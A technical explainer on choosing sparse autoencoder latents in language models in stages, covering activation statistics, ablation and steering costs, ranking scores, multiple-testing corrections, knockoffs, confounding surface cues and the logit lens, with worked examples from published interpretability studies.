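# Selecting sparse autoencoder latents in stages: statistical filters, causal ablation, co-activation checks and audition

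## What a sparse autoencoder latent is and why selection runs in stages

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Researchers use latents to find out what a model represents at a given moment, and to change its behaviour by turning a latent up or down. An SAE has tens of thousands of latents, sometimes millions, but a project that wants to explain one behaviour or repair one fault can use perhaps a dozen. Researchers usually narrow them down in stages, running a quick test on every latent and slower tests on those that remain.

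### Activations, the residual stream and logits

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The model is a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream. In Qwen3-8B, one of the open models that the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers, the vector has 4,096 entries and there are 36 layers. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a large set of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones, so an edit to it can affect all of them. Activations are the values the model computes as it runs, in the residual stream or elsewhere.

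After the last layer the model turns the final vector into one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the probability of token $t$ follows from them:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{\ell_u}}$$

Adding a constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so only differences between logits matter here. Many tests of a latent's effect therefore measure a difference. For example, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) give the model the words "The teacher" and measure the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", which equals the difference between the two logits.

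A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so activations are hard to interpret one entry at a time. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the common explanation that the model represents more features than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a combination of many neurons. An SAE is an attempt to separate these features.

### The autoencoder

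Let $x$ be the residual-stream vector at one token, with $n$ entries. The SAE has an encoder, which produces $M$ latent activations with $M$ much larger than $n$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

For a single latent $j$, the encoder takes the dot product of the input $x$ with a learned vector, adds a bias, and applies $\sigma$, which sets small or negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each activation $f_j(x)$ by the latent's decoder direction $d_j$, which is column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds everything up. In *Gemma Scope*, the directions all have length one, so $f_j(x)$ is the length of latent $j$'s contribution.

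Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on using many latents at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

Early SAEs used the L1 penalty, where $S$ is the sum of the activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that this shrinks every active latent towards zero. They replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and zeroes the others. Lieberum and colleagues instead penalise the L0 norm, which is the number of active latents, and give each latent its own learned threshold (the JumpReLU function). Shu and colleagues explain that raising the coefficient $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but degrades the reconstruction, and that with no penalty at all the SAE could copy its input without separating anything.

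The reconstruction is never perfect, and it helps to carry the leftover explicitly:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon(x)$$

The error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is large enough to matter. It accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the activation variance in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a very small model. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with a 16-million-latent SAE's reconstruction, the language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

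Much of the literature uses "feature" for both a unit of the dictionary and the concept that unit supposedly represents. Lieberum and colleagues reserve "latent" for the unit. The distinction is useful because selection is meant to determine whether a latent matches a concept. Sometimes the match is systematically poor. In feature splitting, the SAE divides one concept among several narrower latents. In feature absorption, a specific latent replaces a general one in some cases where the general one should activate. For example, a latent for cities might not activate on "Paris" because a Paris latent already covers it.

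Open dictionaries commonly have between 16,384 and 131,072 latents per layer. *Gemma Scope* covers that range and adds a few dictionaries with about a million latents, as does *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) for the newer Gemma 3 models. The SAEs for Qwen3-8B, one per layer, each have 65,536 latents, 16 times the width of the residual stream. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, used 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o.

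### Ablation and steering

Watching when a latent fires requires no interference with the model. Finding out whether it matters does, and two edits to the residual stream do most of the work. Ablation removes the latent's contribution:

$$x' = x - f_j(x)\,d_j$$

In the gentler variant, mean ablation, the latent goes to a reference average $\bar{f}_j$ instead of zero, so that $x' = x + (\bar{f}_j - f_j(x))\,d_j$. Steering adds the direction whether or not the latent was active:

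$$x' = x + \alpha\,d_j$$

A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the latent and a negative one suppresses it. After either edit, the model continues from $x'$, and the experimenter compares its output with that of an unedited run.

These equations keep the SAE error in place, as does the formulation in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026). *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) instead raises the latent's activation and passes all the latents through the decoder, which replaces $x$ with its reconstruction and discards $\varepsilon(x)$. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) defines mean ablation without the encoder, by replacing the activation vector's projection on $d_j$ with the projection's average. Decoder directions are not orthogonal, so that projection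 also includes part of what other latents contribute, and "ablating latent $j$" can mean different edits in different papers.

The size of an ablation depends on how strongly the latent was active. Zero ablation of an inactive latent changes nothing, even if the latent's direction can strongly affect the model. With steering, the experimenter chooses the size of the change regardless of the latent's activation.

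### The cost of testing everything

Take one layer of Qwen3-8B, with its 65,536 latents, and 200 prompts. Measuring the effect of ablating one latent on one prompt takes one run of the model, a forward pass. For every latent on every prompt that comes to

$$65{,}536 \times 200 = 13{,}107{,}200 \text{ forward passes.}$$

Activation statistics take far less compute because one pass over a prompt is enough for all the latents. The pass yields $x$ at every position, and multiplying by $W_{\text{enc}}$ then gives all 65,536 activations. Covering the whole dictionary takes 200 passes. If the statistics cut the field to 300 latents, ablating those takes another $300 \times 200 = 60{,}000$ passes, and the two steps together use less than half a per cent of the passes in the full screen. At an assumed 50 passes a second, the full screen takes three days, the statistics four seconds and ablating the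 shortlist twenty minutes.

Three days is bearable, but the full screen can be made faster. Zero ablation of a silent latent does nothing, so only latents that fire on a prompt need a run. With 50 active latents per token (one of the two settings in *Qwen-Scope*) and prompts of 100 tokens, at most 5,000 latents can fire on any prompt. This reduces the full screen to at most a million passes, which would take under six hours. Someone studying a single behaviour in one layer of a modest model could ablate every latent that fires.

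The case for staging gets stronger as the model and the number of latents grow. Screening all 36 layers without the shortcut would take over a hundred days at the same speed, and screening 2.1 million latents on the same 200 prompts would need 420 million passes of a much larger model. Steering takes even more compute, because the shortcut for silent latents doesn't apply and each trial requires generating a completion token by token and then grading it. Wang and colleagues measured misalignment on 44 prompts. At one completion per prompt, steering with all 2.1 million latents would produce 92.4 million completions to grade, against 44,000 for the 1,000 latents they shortlisted by activation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say they steered with only a subset because of the compute required.

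### The four stages

The table below lists the stages in order. Ablation takes more work per latent than the statistics, and audition takes more still. The co-activation check takes little work because it reuses activations from the first stage, but it runs just before audition so that nobody judges the same thing twice. The first two rows continue the example. The later counts are only illustrative and assume that 50 latents pass the ablation stage and 30 remain after the duplicates are removed.

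| Stage | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation statistics | Does the latent fire more on texts with the behaviour than on texts without it? | 200 passes for all 65,536 latents |
| Ablation | Does the output change without the latent's contribution? | 60,000 passes for 300 latents |
| Co-activation | Does the latent duplicate another survivor? | No new passes; 1,225 pairs to compare among 50 latents |
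| Audition | What does the latent do, and is it what the project needs? | 2,400 completions to judge for 30 latents, with 20 prompts and 4 steering strengths, plus the texts on which each latent fires |

The second stage, causal ablation, is needed because the statistical filters in the first cannot replace it. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a statistical importance test ranked first barely changed that probability. Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter of the size, so that latent had been making the right answer less likely. They chose the example after the fact, as an illustration, but they also prove a general result. Ordinary prompts show only how the output varies along directions in which activations naturally vary. When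 an intervention pushes the model in a direction outside that range, activation data alone cannot determine the size or sign of the effect.

Latents are also selected in stages outside language models. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) first checks latents for association and selectivity. It then tests the causal relevance of those that pass, using ablation to compare them with control latents that have similar firing rates.

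Later stages can remove a latent that an early filter wrongly kept, but they cannot recover one that it wrongly dropped. The dropped latent never gets an ablation result, so the records do not show the mistake. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge this limitation in the earlier OpenAI work. The latents whose activation differs most between two models need not cause the behaviour, so a screen that starts from them may miss the ones that matter most. In both of their case studies, the top hundred latents by activation difference included fewer that could steer the model than the top hundred by a gradient-based estimate of effect. Wang and colleagues ranked latents by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning on bad advice, so any latent whose activation fell ranked near the bottom, whatever its influence. A later OpenAI post on the same phenomenon, *Helpful assistant features suppress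 emergent misalignment*, reported latents that suppress the bad behaviour. Early thresholds should therefore be as loose as the ablation budget allows.

### Usable for what

Whether a latent deserves to survive depends on the job, and there are at least three jobs with different entrance requirements.

A latent used for detection must fire on texts that contain what it is meant to detect and not on other texts. This must also hold for texts that weren't used to select the latent. The toxicity classifier in *Qwen-Scope* is an example of this use. Such a classifier can work whether or not the model itself relies on the latent, so ablation is the wrong filter and may discard good detectors.

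A latent is useful for control if adjusting it changes what the model writes in the intended direction without wrecking the text. In one *Qwen-Scope* case, a model answering an English prompt slipped into Chinese, and the mixing stopped when the team suppressed a strongly active Chinese-language latent. How well a latent detects a concept is a poor guide to whether it can control the output, because Arad and colleagues found that the latents that track the input are rarely the ones that drive the output.

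To explain what the model did in a particular run, a latent must also have affected that run at the strength it actually had. Marks and colleagues test a set of latents together by setting everything outside the set to its average and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 components (latents and error terms) accounted for most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

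Control and explanation are easy to confuse because both involve intervening on the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish latents that could cause a given completion, which matter for control, from latents that did cause it, which matter for explanation. A latent that is inactive on every test prompt cannot have caused any of the completions, but it may still work very well for steering. Researchers who want control but copy their ablation stage from a study of mechanisms will discard that latent before testing it for steering.

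## Filtering by activation statistics

The first stage ranks every latent by how much its activations differ between texts with the behaviour under study and texts without it. It often removes more than 99% of latents, so the results depend heavily on how the researcher sets it up.

### Building and splitting the contrast set

The two groups make up the contrast set. Ideally they differ only in the behaviour, and the surest way to get close to that is to write texts in pairs, such as the same question with an honest answer and with a flattering one. Ready-made collections are larger but differ from each other in many ways. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 texts of step-by-step reasoning with 1,000 passages of general web text, as earlier studies had, to find out what such a comparison selects.

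The researcher then splits the contrast set into three parts: a discovery part for ranking the latents, a validation part for choosing settings such as how many latents to keep, and a test part, unused until the end, for computing the reported numbers. All variants of a text go into the same part, because otherwise the parts wouldn't be independent.

The split matters because the highest scores in a long ranking tend to overstate the real effect. If there are 200 texts on each side and none of the 65,536 latents is related to the behaviour, the standardised difference (defined below) will still have a standard deviation of about 0.1 from sampling alone. If the latents behave like independent normal variables, the largest of the 65,536 values will be around 0.43, which could easily be mistaken for a real effect. On new texts, the same latent's difference would fall to about zero.

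### Token positions and pooling

A latent has one activation per token, and the ranking needs one number per text. With $f_j(x,t)$ as the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens, the usual choices are the maximum, the mean and the last token:

$$a_j(x) = \max_t f_j(x,t), \qquad a_j(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_j(x,t), \qquad a_j(x) = f_j(x,T)$$

Ranking latents by their maximum activation suits those that fire on only a few tokens. If a latent reaches 10 on one token out of 64 and 0 on the others, its mean is 0.16, which is easy to lose among latents that fire weakly on every token. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) compared the two methods for selecting latents for steering. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse, Gemma-2 2B refused 44.6 per cent of requests without steering, 67.5 per cent with latents selected by maximum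 pooling, and none with latents selected by mean pooling. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token, the two methods gave identical results.

A latent's maximum activation tends to be higher in longer texts, because the latent has more chances to fire. Ma and colleagues cut every text to 64 tokens, which removes this problem. The mean activation is better for a property that runs through a whole text, such as its language, and the activation on the last token is a natural choice when the model is about to give a one-word answer.

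The choice of token positions matters as well as the pooling method, because activations reflect what the model is reading in the prompt or writing in its output. Cho and colleagues use only generated tokens because they want to change the output, and they report that switching three rival methods from prompt tokens to generated tokens improved those methods too. A detector for users' messages should use prompt tokens.

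### Dead, rare and dense latents

Before ranking latents, researchers usually filter them by activation density, the share of tokens on which a latent is active. Dead latents can be dropped without loss. For rare latents, the sensible minimum density depends on the size of the contrast set. With 200 texts on each side, a latent that fires on six positive texts and no negative ones has an exact p-value of 0.015, so no latent that fires on six texts or fewer can pass a test at 0.01. The contrast set is too small to test such latents at that threshold, so it is better to list them as untested than as rejected.

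A density cut-off must specify whether it applies to the share of tokens or the share of texts on which a latent fires. If a latent fires on 1 per cent of tokens, independently from one token to the next, it fires at least once in 47 per cent of 64-token texts. If it fires on 10 per cent of tokens, that figure rises to 99.9 per cent.

Dense latents are 1removed because a latent that is active almost everywhere is unlikely to be specific to one behaviour. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, apply a strict version of this filter. They look for latents behind qualities such as civility in public comments at council meetings, and they drop any latent active on more than 1 per cent of the training data or more than 70 per cent of the corpus under study. They also drop latents with no variance and those whose published descriptions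 contain words such as "punctuation" or "code".

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines dense latents as those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. It argues that they aren't a fault of SAE training, though some researchers regard them as one and add penalties to prevent them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues took the dense latents of an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace those latents span from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The density therefore comes from the model's activations and isn't an accident of training.

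Sun and colleagues also found that most dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair covers the two ends of one axis. They identified roles for some dense latents, which include tracking the position in a sentence or paragraph, marking content words such as nouns and verbs, affecting the model's confidence in its prediction, and promoting next tokens that begin with a particular letter. But Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, mostly in one model, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The retraining experiment shows that the subspace is real, but it does not show that each dense latent is a meaningful unit, because an SAE could span the same subspace with many different sets of directions.

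Dense latents are few enough to review separately. In that late layer, 21 letter-promoting latents made up a fifth of the dense ones, which implies about 105 dense latents in a dictionary of 16,384. Ranking them on a separate list takes almost no extra work, whereas deleting them would hurt a project on, say, the model's confidence.

A contrast set would miss one kind of dense latent anyway. Some pairs of latents in the middle layers seem to represent whatever topics the current text contains, such as facts about a casino versus its search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare versus a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered with such pairs and asked a judge model which end of the pair each completion matched. For the eleven pairs that steered best, the judge found 2 to 5 per cent of completions unclear when it had examples from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when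 the examples came from other texts. A fixed label cannot describe a latent whose meaning changes from text to text.

### Scores for ranking

For latent $j$, $\bar a_j^+$ and $\bar a_j^-$ are the mean pooled activations on the positive and negative texts, and $q_j^+$ and $q_j^-$ are the shares of those texts on which the latent fires. When the two groups are the same size, the pooled standard deviation $s_j$ is the square root of the average of their variances.

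| Score | Definition | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | $\bar a_j^+ - \bar a_j^-$ | The absolute size of the change matters and the latents share a scale |
| Standardised difference (Cohen's d) | $(\bar a_j^+ - \bar a_j^-)/s_j$ | Latents differ in scale and most of them fire fairly often |
| Firing-rate ratio | $(q_j^+ + \epsilon)/(q_j^- + \epsilon)$ | The target may be rare, and whether a latent fires matters more than how strongly |
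| Correlation with the outcome | $\mathrm{Cov}(a_j, y)/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(a_j)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}$ | Each text has its own result $y$, such as a right answer or a grade |
| AUROC | $P(a_j^+ > a_j^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a_j^+ = a_j^-)$ | The latent will serve as a detector, or a few huge activations distort the means |
| Coefficient in an L1-regularised probe | $\beta_j$ in a joint fit, described below | The project needs a small set of latents that work together |

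AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive text activates the latent more than a random negative one, with ties counting half. A latent that ranks the texts no better than chance scores 0.5. The constant $\epsilon$, which Ma and colleagues set to 0.01, keeps the firing-rate ratio finite when a latent never fires on the negative texts.

The scores disagree mainly about rare latents. Compare a rare latent that fires on 2 per cent of positive texts and no negative ones with a common latent that fires on 60 per cent of positive and 20 per cent of negative texts, both with an activation of 1 whenever they fire:

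| Score | Rare latent (2% against 0%) | Common latent (60% against 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Cohen's d | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| AUROC | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Firing-rate ratio, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Only the ratio ranks the rare latent equally with the common one. The other statistics rank it lower, even though it never fired on a negative text. However, the ratio also ranks latents highly when they fired on a few positive texts by chance.

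Correlation often ranks latents in the same order as Cohen's d. This happens when $y$ is the group label and the groups are equal in size, because then $r = d/\sqrt{d^2+4}$, which always increases with $d$. Correlation adds information only when $y$ is a different quantity, such as whether the model got the answer right.

Minimum thresholds can matter more than the choice of score. Ma and colleagues required a d of at least 0.3, an AUROC of at least 0.6 and a corrected p-value of at most 0.01, and then took the top 100 latents. In one configuration, they repeated the ranking with AUROC and with the firing-rate ratio and got largely the same latents. The thresholds probably contributed to this agreement, because they had already removed the rare latents, on which the scores disagree. A latent that never fires on negative texts must fire on 20 per cent of positive texts to reach an AUROC of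 0.6.

### Correlation with task outcomes

In CorrSteer, Cho and colleagues score a model's responses on a task and correlate the scores with each latent's maximum activation over the generated tokens, so they don't need a contrast set. They compute the correlations from running sums instead of storing the activations, and a full run on 4,000 samples takes about nine minutes on one graphics card. One version steers with the most positively correlated latent from every layer at once, each at its average activation on successful responses. A stricter version keeps only the latents that improve results on validation data.

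On Gemma-2 2B, steering with one latent per layer raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 52.2 to 55.5 per cent, and refusals on HarmBench from 46.6 to 73.8 per cent. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 54.4 to 40.3 per cent and varied greatly between runs. Cho and colleagues give 100 samples as the minimum but found stable results only from about 4,000. The HarmBench result is based on 108 samples.

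The stricter version gives a rough estimate of how often correlated latents are also useful. On Llama-3.1 8B, 27 of 31 latents passed validation for HarmBench, but only 5 of 31 did for MMLU-Pro, a harder variant of MMLU. A high correlation therefore makes a latent worth testing, but is weak evidence that it is useful.

Cho and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment with shuffled labels and with random latents as controls. Accuracy fell to about 6 per cent in both cases. This is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, although they call it near chance, so these interventions stopped the model from answering properly. The controls show that the wrong latents do harm, but the gain over the unsteered model is better evidence for the selected latents.

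Selection by outcome finds any latent that correlates with the outcome as the researcher has defined it. For HarmBench the outcome was refusal, and in a test of different steering strengths on one random seed, the standard strength raised refusals of harmful requests from 46.4 to 60.4 per cent and refusals of safe requests from 2.4 to 21.9 per cent. The selected latents apparently promote refusing in general. For MMLU, 11 of the 25 selected latents concerned formatting, such as colons and code syntax. Steering without them kept 89 per cent of the gain, so formatting accounted for little of the improvement, but researchers could not have known this from the correlations. A screen for multiple-choice questions can also filter out such latents in advance.

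### Probes and persistence

The first five scores treat each latent alone. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, weighs them together. With labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and $a(x_i)$ as the vector of pooled activations, the L1-regularised version minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(\beta_0+\beta^\top a(x_i))}\right)+\lambda\sum_j \lvert\beta_j\rvert$$

The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of latents. The list is unstable, because when two latents carry nearly the same information, the fit may keep either one. The coefficients also change with the set of candidate latents.

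Feldman and colleagues deal with the instability by ranking latents on persistence. They first standardise each latent's activations and compute the absolute difference in means between the two classes. They then fit a separate probe on the top 16 latents, the top 32, and so on up to 256, choosing the penalty by cross-validation. Each fit ranks its latents by coefficient size, and a latent's final rank is its median position across the fits. This favours latents that stay important regardless of which others are in the probe. It can't make up for a low ranking in the initial comparison, since a latent outside the top 128 enters only the largest fit. Finally, they choose by hand from the resulting list the latents whose descriptions suit the research question.

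A probe can also suggest how many latents are enough. In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) start with no latents and gradually loosen the penalty. After each step, they test on held-out texts whether the full dictionary still predicts the label better than the selected latents, and stop when the difference is no longer significant. Their SAE works on text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of whole documents, but the rule carries over to a language model's activations. With few held-out texts, it will stop too early because the test lacks the power to detect the remaining difference.

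### Testing 65,536 latents at once

A p-value is the probability that a useless latent would do at least this well by luck. If all 65,536 latents were useless, a threshold of 0.01 would let through about 655 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so that there is at most a 5 per cent chance of even one false hit:

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6\times10^{-7}$$

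This is hard on rare latents. Take one that fires on 4 of 200 positive texts and none of 200 negative ones. If it had no preference, the chance that all four texts would come from the positive side is

$$\frac{200\times199\times198\times197}{400\times399\times398\times397}\approx 0.06$$

The latent fires on no negative texts, yet it fails even the ordinary 0.05 test. To pass the Bonferroni threshold, it would have to fire on 20 of the 200 positive texts and still on no negative ones. Even if dropping silent latents first cut the number of tests from 65,536 to 5,000, the requirement would fall only to 17 texts. Using more texts helps more. With about 1,050 positive and 1,050 negative texts, a latent that fires on 2 per cent of the positive texts and none of the negative ones would pass.

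A less strict standard limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless latents among those selected. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of the $M$ latents from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/M$, where $q$ is the tolerated share, and keeps the first $k$ latents. With $q = 0.1$ and 100 latents selected, the threshold is about 0.00015, which the selective latent can meet by firing on 13 positive texts.

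How strict the filter should be depends on how its results will be used. If the shortlisted latents go straight to ablation, false hits only waste computing time. Ablating all 655 on 200 prompts takes 131,000 forward passes, or about 44 minutes at 50 passes a second, so an uncorrected ranking is quite reasonable. The correction is needed for a claim, based only on the statistics, that a certain number of latents carry information about sentiment.

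### Model-X knockoffs

Latents are correlated with one another, which complicates the p-value methods and makes it hard to tell an informative latent from one that merely fires alongside it. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a statistical method called Model-X knockoffs, which gives each latent a synthetic double as its own control. He applied it to Pythia-70M, with 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative:

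1. He cut the SAE's 32,768 latents to the 512 with the highest average activation, because the next step has to estimate how all the latents vary together and needs more texts than latents.
2. He generated a knockoff $\tilde a_j$ for each latent without using the labels. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the latents, the knockoffs have the same covariances among themselves, and $\tilde a_j$ has the same covariance $\Sigma_{jk}$ with every other latent $k$ as the original. Only its covariance with its own original is lower, $\Sigma_{jj}-s$.
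3. He trained one L1-regularised probe on all 1,024 columns to predict the sentiment.
4. He computed $W_j = \lvert\beta_j\rvert - \lvert\tilde\beta_j\rvert$, the original's coefficient minus the knockoff's, both in absolute size. If a latent adds nothing to what the other latents reveal about the label, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive.
5. He selected every latent with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest value of $t$ that satisfies

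$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

The last step works because useless latents fall evenly on both sides of zero, so the number far below zero estimates how many false hits lie equally far above it. Adding 1 makes the estimate cautious and means that at $q = 0.1$ the method returns either no latents or at least ten.

With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. This implies that at most 11 latents were at or below −0.158, because the rule adds one to that count before dividing by 129, and 12/129 is under 0.1 while 13/129 is over it. A probe reached 77.4 per cent accuracy, but only on its training sentences.

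The promised 10 per cent depends on the knockoffs having the right distribution. Enkhbayar draws them from a normal distribution, but latent activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, so 10 per cent is better read as a target than a guarantee. The results also don't support his conclusion that the other three quarters of the 512 latents carry no signal for the task. A latent can miss the threshold because there is too little data or because another latent carries the same information. The method measures only what each latent adds to the rest, so both halves of a split feature might fail.

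The first cut may lose more useful latents than any other step. It dropped 32,256 latents, over 98 per cent of the dictionary, before testing any of them against the labels. It favoured latents that are active often, and seven of the ten best latents fired on more than half of the inputs. But the third best fired on only 5.2 per cent, so rare latents can be informative, and nobody knows how many other informative ones the cut removed. Filtering by the number of texts in which a latent fires would have removed fewer rare latents, though the method would still have had to keep far fewer than 4,096 latents.

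### Surface cues

Statistical tests guard against chance differences, but not against confounds in the contrast set. If the positive texts are longer, contain more numbered lists or use the word "therefore" more often, latents that respond to those properties will pass every test above, and will pass again on held-out texts from the same source.

Ma and colleagues measured how common this is among supposed reasoning latents. Their main experiments covered 14 configurations, using two Gemma 3 models, a DeepSeek reasoning model and two collections of reasoning texts. In each configuration, they took the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's d. They found the tokens on which each latent fired most strongly and inserted a few of them, typically three, into 64-token passages of ordinary web text. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and counted the strongest effect.

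Between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents responded with an increase of at least 0.2 standard deviations. That threshold is low, but between 23 and 66 per cent also exceeded 0.8, conventionally a large effect. The older Gemma 2 models were less sensitive, with 43 per cent of latents responding in two of their configurations. Putting the tokens at the start of the passage was usually the most effective method, so the latents hardly needed a suitable context.

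Ma and colleagues ran a second test on the latents that did not respond. They gave Gemini 3 Pro examples of a latent's activity and asked it to guess the pattern. It then wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that should not. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the latent's activation reached half of its maximum on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. They tested 248 latents this way and judged none to be genuine reasoning latents. One latent, for example, fired on arithmetic solutions written in the first person ("I need to", "I should") and equally on a description of someone assembling a bookshelf in the same style, but not on the arithmetic written in an impersonal style.

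That is strong evidence against taking the contrast at face value, but weaker evidence that no reasoning latents exist. The search could stop after finding three failures of each kind, so a latent that was right on most texts could still fail. Some of the paraphrases also removed the deliberation along with the wording. One replaced deliberation about where to begin with a conclusion about biased training data. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model may spread its reasoning over many latents.

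They also suggest why SAEs might favour cues. Suppose reasoning texts share one fixed direction, such as the one for "wait", with strength $a$, plus a component of total size $b$ that varies from text to text and spreads evenly over $m$ other directions. An L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and zeroes those smaller than that. With $a = b = 1$, $m = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps 0.8 of its strength. The other coordinates have a typical size of 0.1 and mostly fall below the cut-off of 0.2, so by their bound at most 5.4 per cent of the varying component's energy survives. This is a simplified model with a fixed dictionary, and real training may find better directions, but it shows how a sparse code could keep the cue and lose most of the reasoning that varies between texts.

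Repeating the selection with texts from another source is an easy safeguard. For the Gemma 3 models, the top-100 lists from the two reasoning collections had only 11 to 32 latents in common. Overlap alone isn't enough, because the shared latents that Ma and colleagues examined also responded to cues such as mathematical notation. Better negative texts help more. If the positive texts contain "let's break this down", some of the negative texts should contain it too, in a passage about something like packing a suitcase. The token test is also easy to reproduce and takes about an hour per configuration on one graphics card, including the ranking.

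A latent that fails can still serve as a detector. For example, one that fires on "I need to" may detect written-out reasoning well as long as models phrase it that way.

### Latents that the statistics miss

Filtering misses some useful latents, however carefully the researcher builds the contrast set. Rare latents are the most obvious case, and the only real fix is to collect more positive texts.

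A concept spread over many latents can be lost in the same way. For example, ten latents might divide a concept evenly, each firing on a different 4 of the 200 positive texts and on no negative ones. Each latent has a p-value of 0.06 and fails, but together they fire on 40 positive texts and no negative ones, which would easily pass the Bonferroni threshold. Pooling latents with similar decoder directions before the test would recover such a group. A probe may also find it if no earlier filter has removed its latents.

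A one-sided ranking, such as the one in OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, puts latents that become less active at the bottom. Feldman and colleagues avoid this by ranking on the absolute difference. Cho and colleagues deliberately exclude negatively correlated latents, after finding that subtracting their directions in every layer reduced accuracy on one test of social bias from 75.4 to 12.2 per cent. But this is a crude test of whether a latent matters, because it subtracts the direction even where the latent is inactive. A two-sided ranking needs no extra computation, but it can only detect a decrease if the latent is active on the negative texts.

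A latent that fires on neither group in the contrast set has no score. A contrast set of medical advice in English therefore can't score latents that fire only on legal advice or Turkish text, even if the behaviour takes the same form there. This gap is easy to measure by running the SAE over a large general corpus and counting the latents that fire there but never in the contrast set.

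## Cheap estimates of a latent's effect on the output

Activation statistics show when a latent fires, but not how much it influences what the model writes. Several methods estimate that influence with less computation than ablation or steering. Some use only the latent's decoder direction, some run the model once per latent on a short prompt, and some use gradients to estimate the influence of every latent in the dictionary at once. A project that only needs a detector can skip these methods.

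### The logit lens

A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final residual-stream vector with a learned vector for that token. These learned vectors form the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies the same calculation to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 for reading a model's intermediate states, and other researchers later applied it to decoder directions:

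$$\ell(d_j) = W_U^\top\, N(d_j)$$

Here $N$ is the model's final normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The largest entries of $\ell(d_j)$ correspond to the tokens the latent should promote. Arad and colleagues found a latent in layer 22 of Gemma-2 2B whose top five tokens were all forms of "hair".

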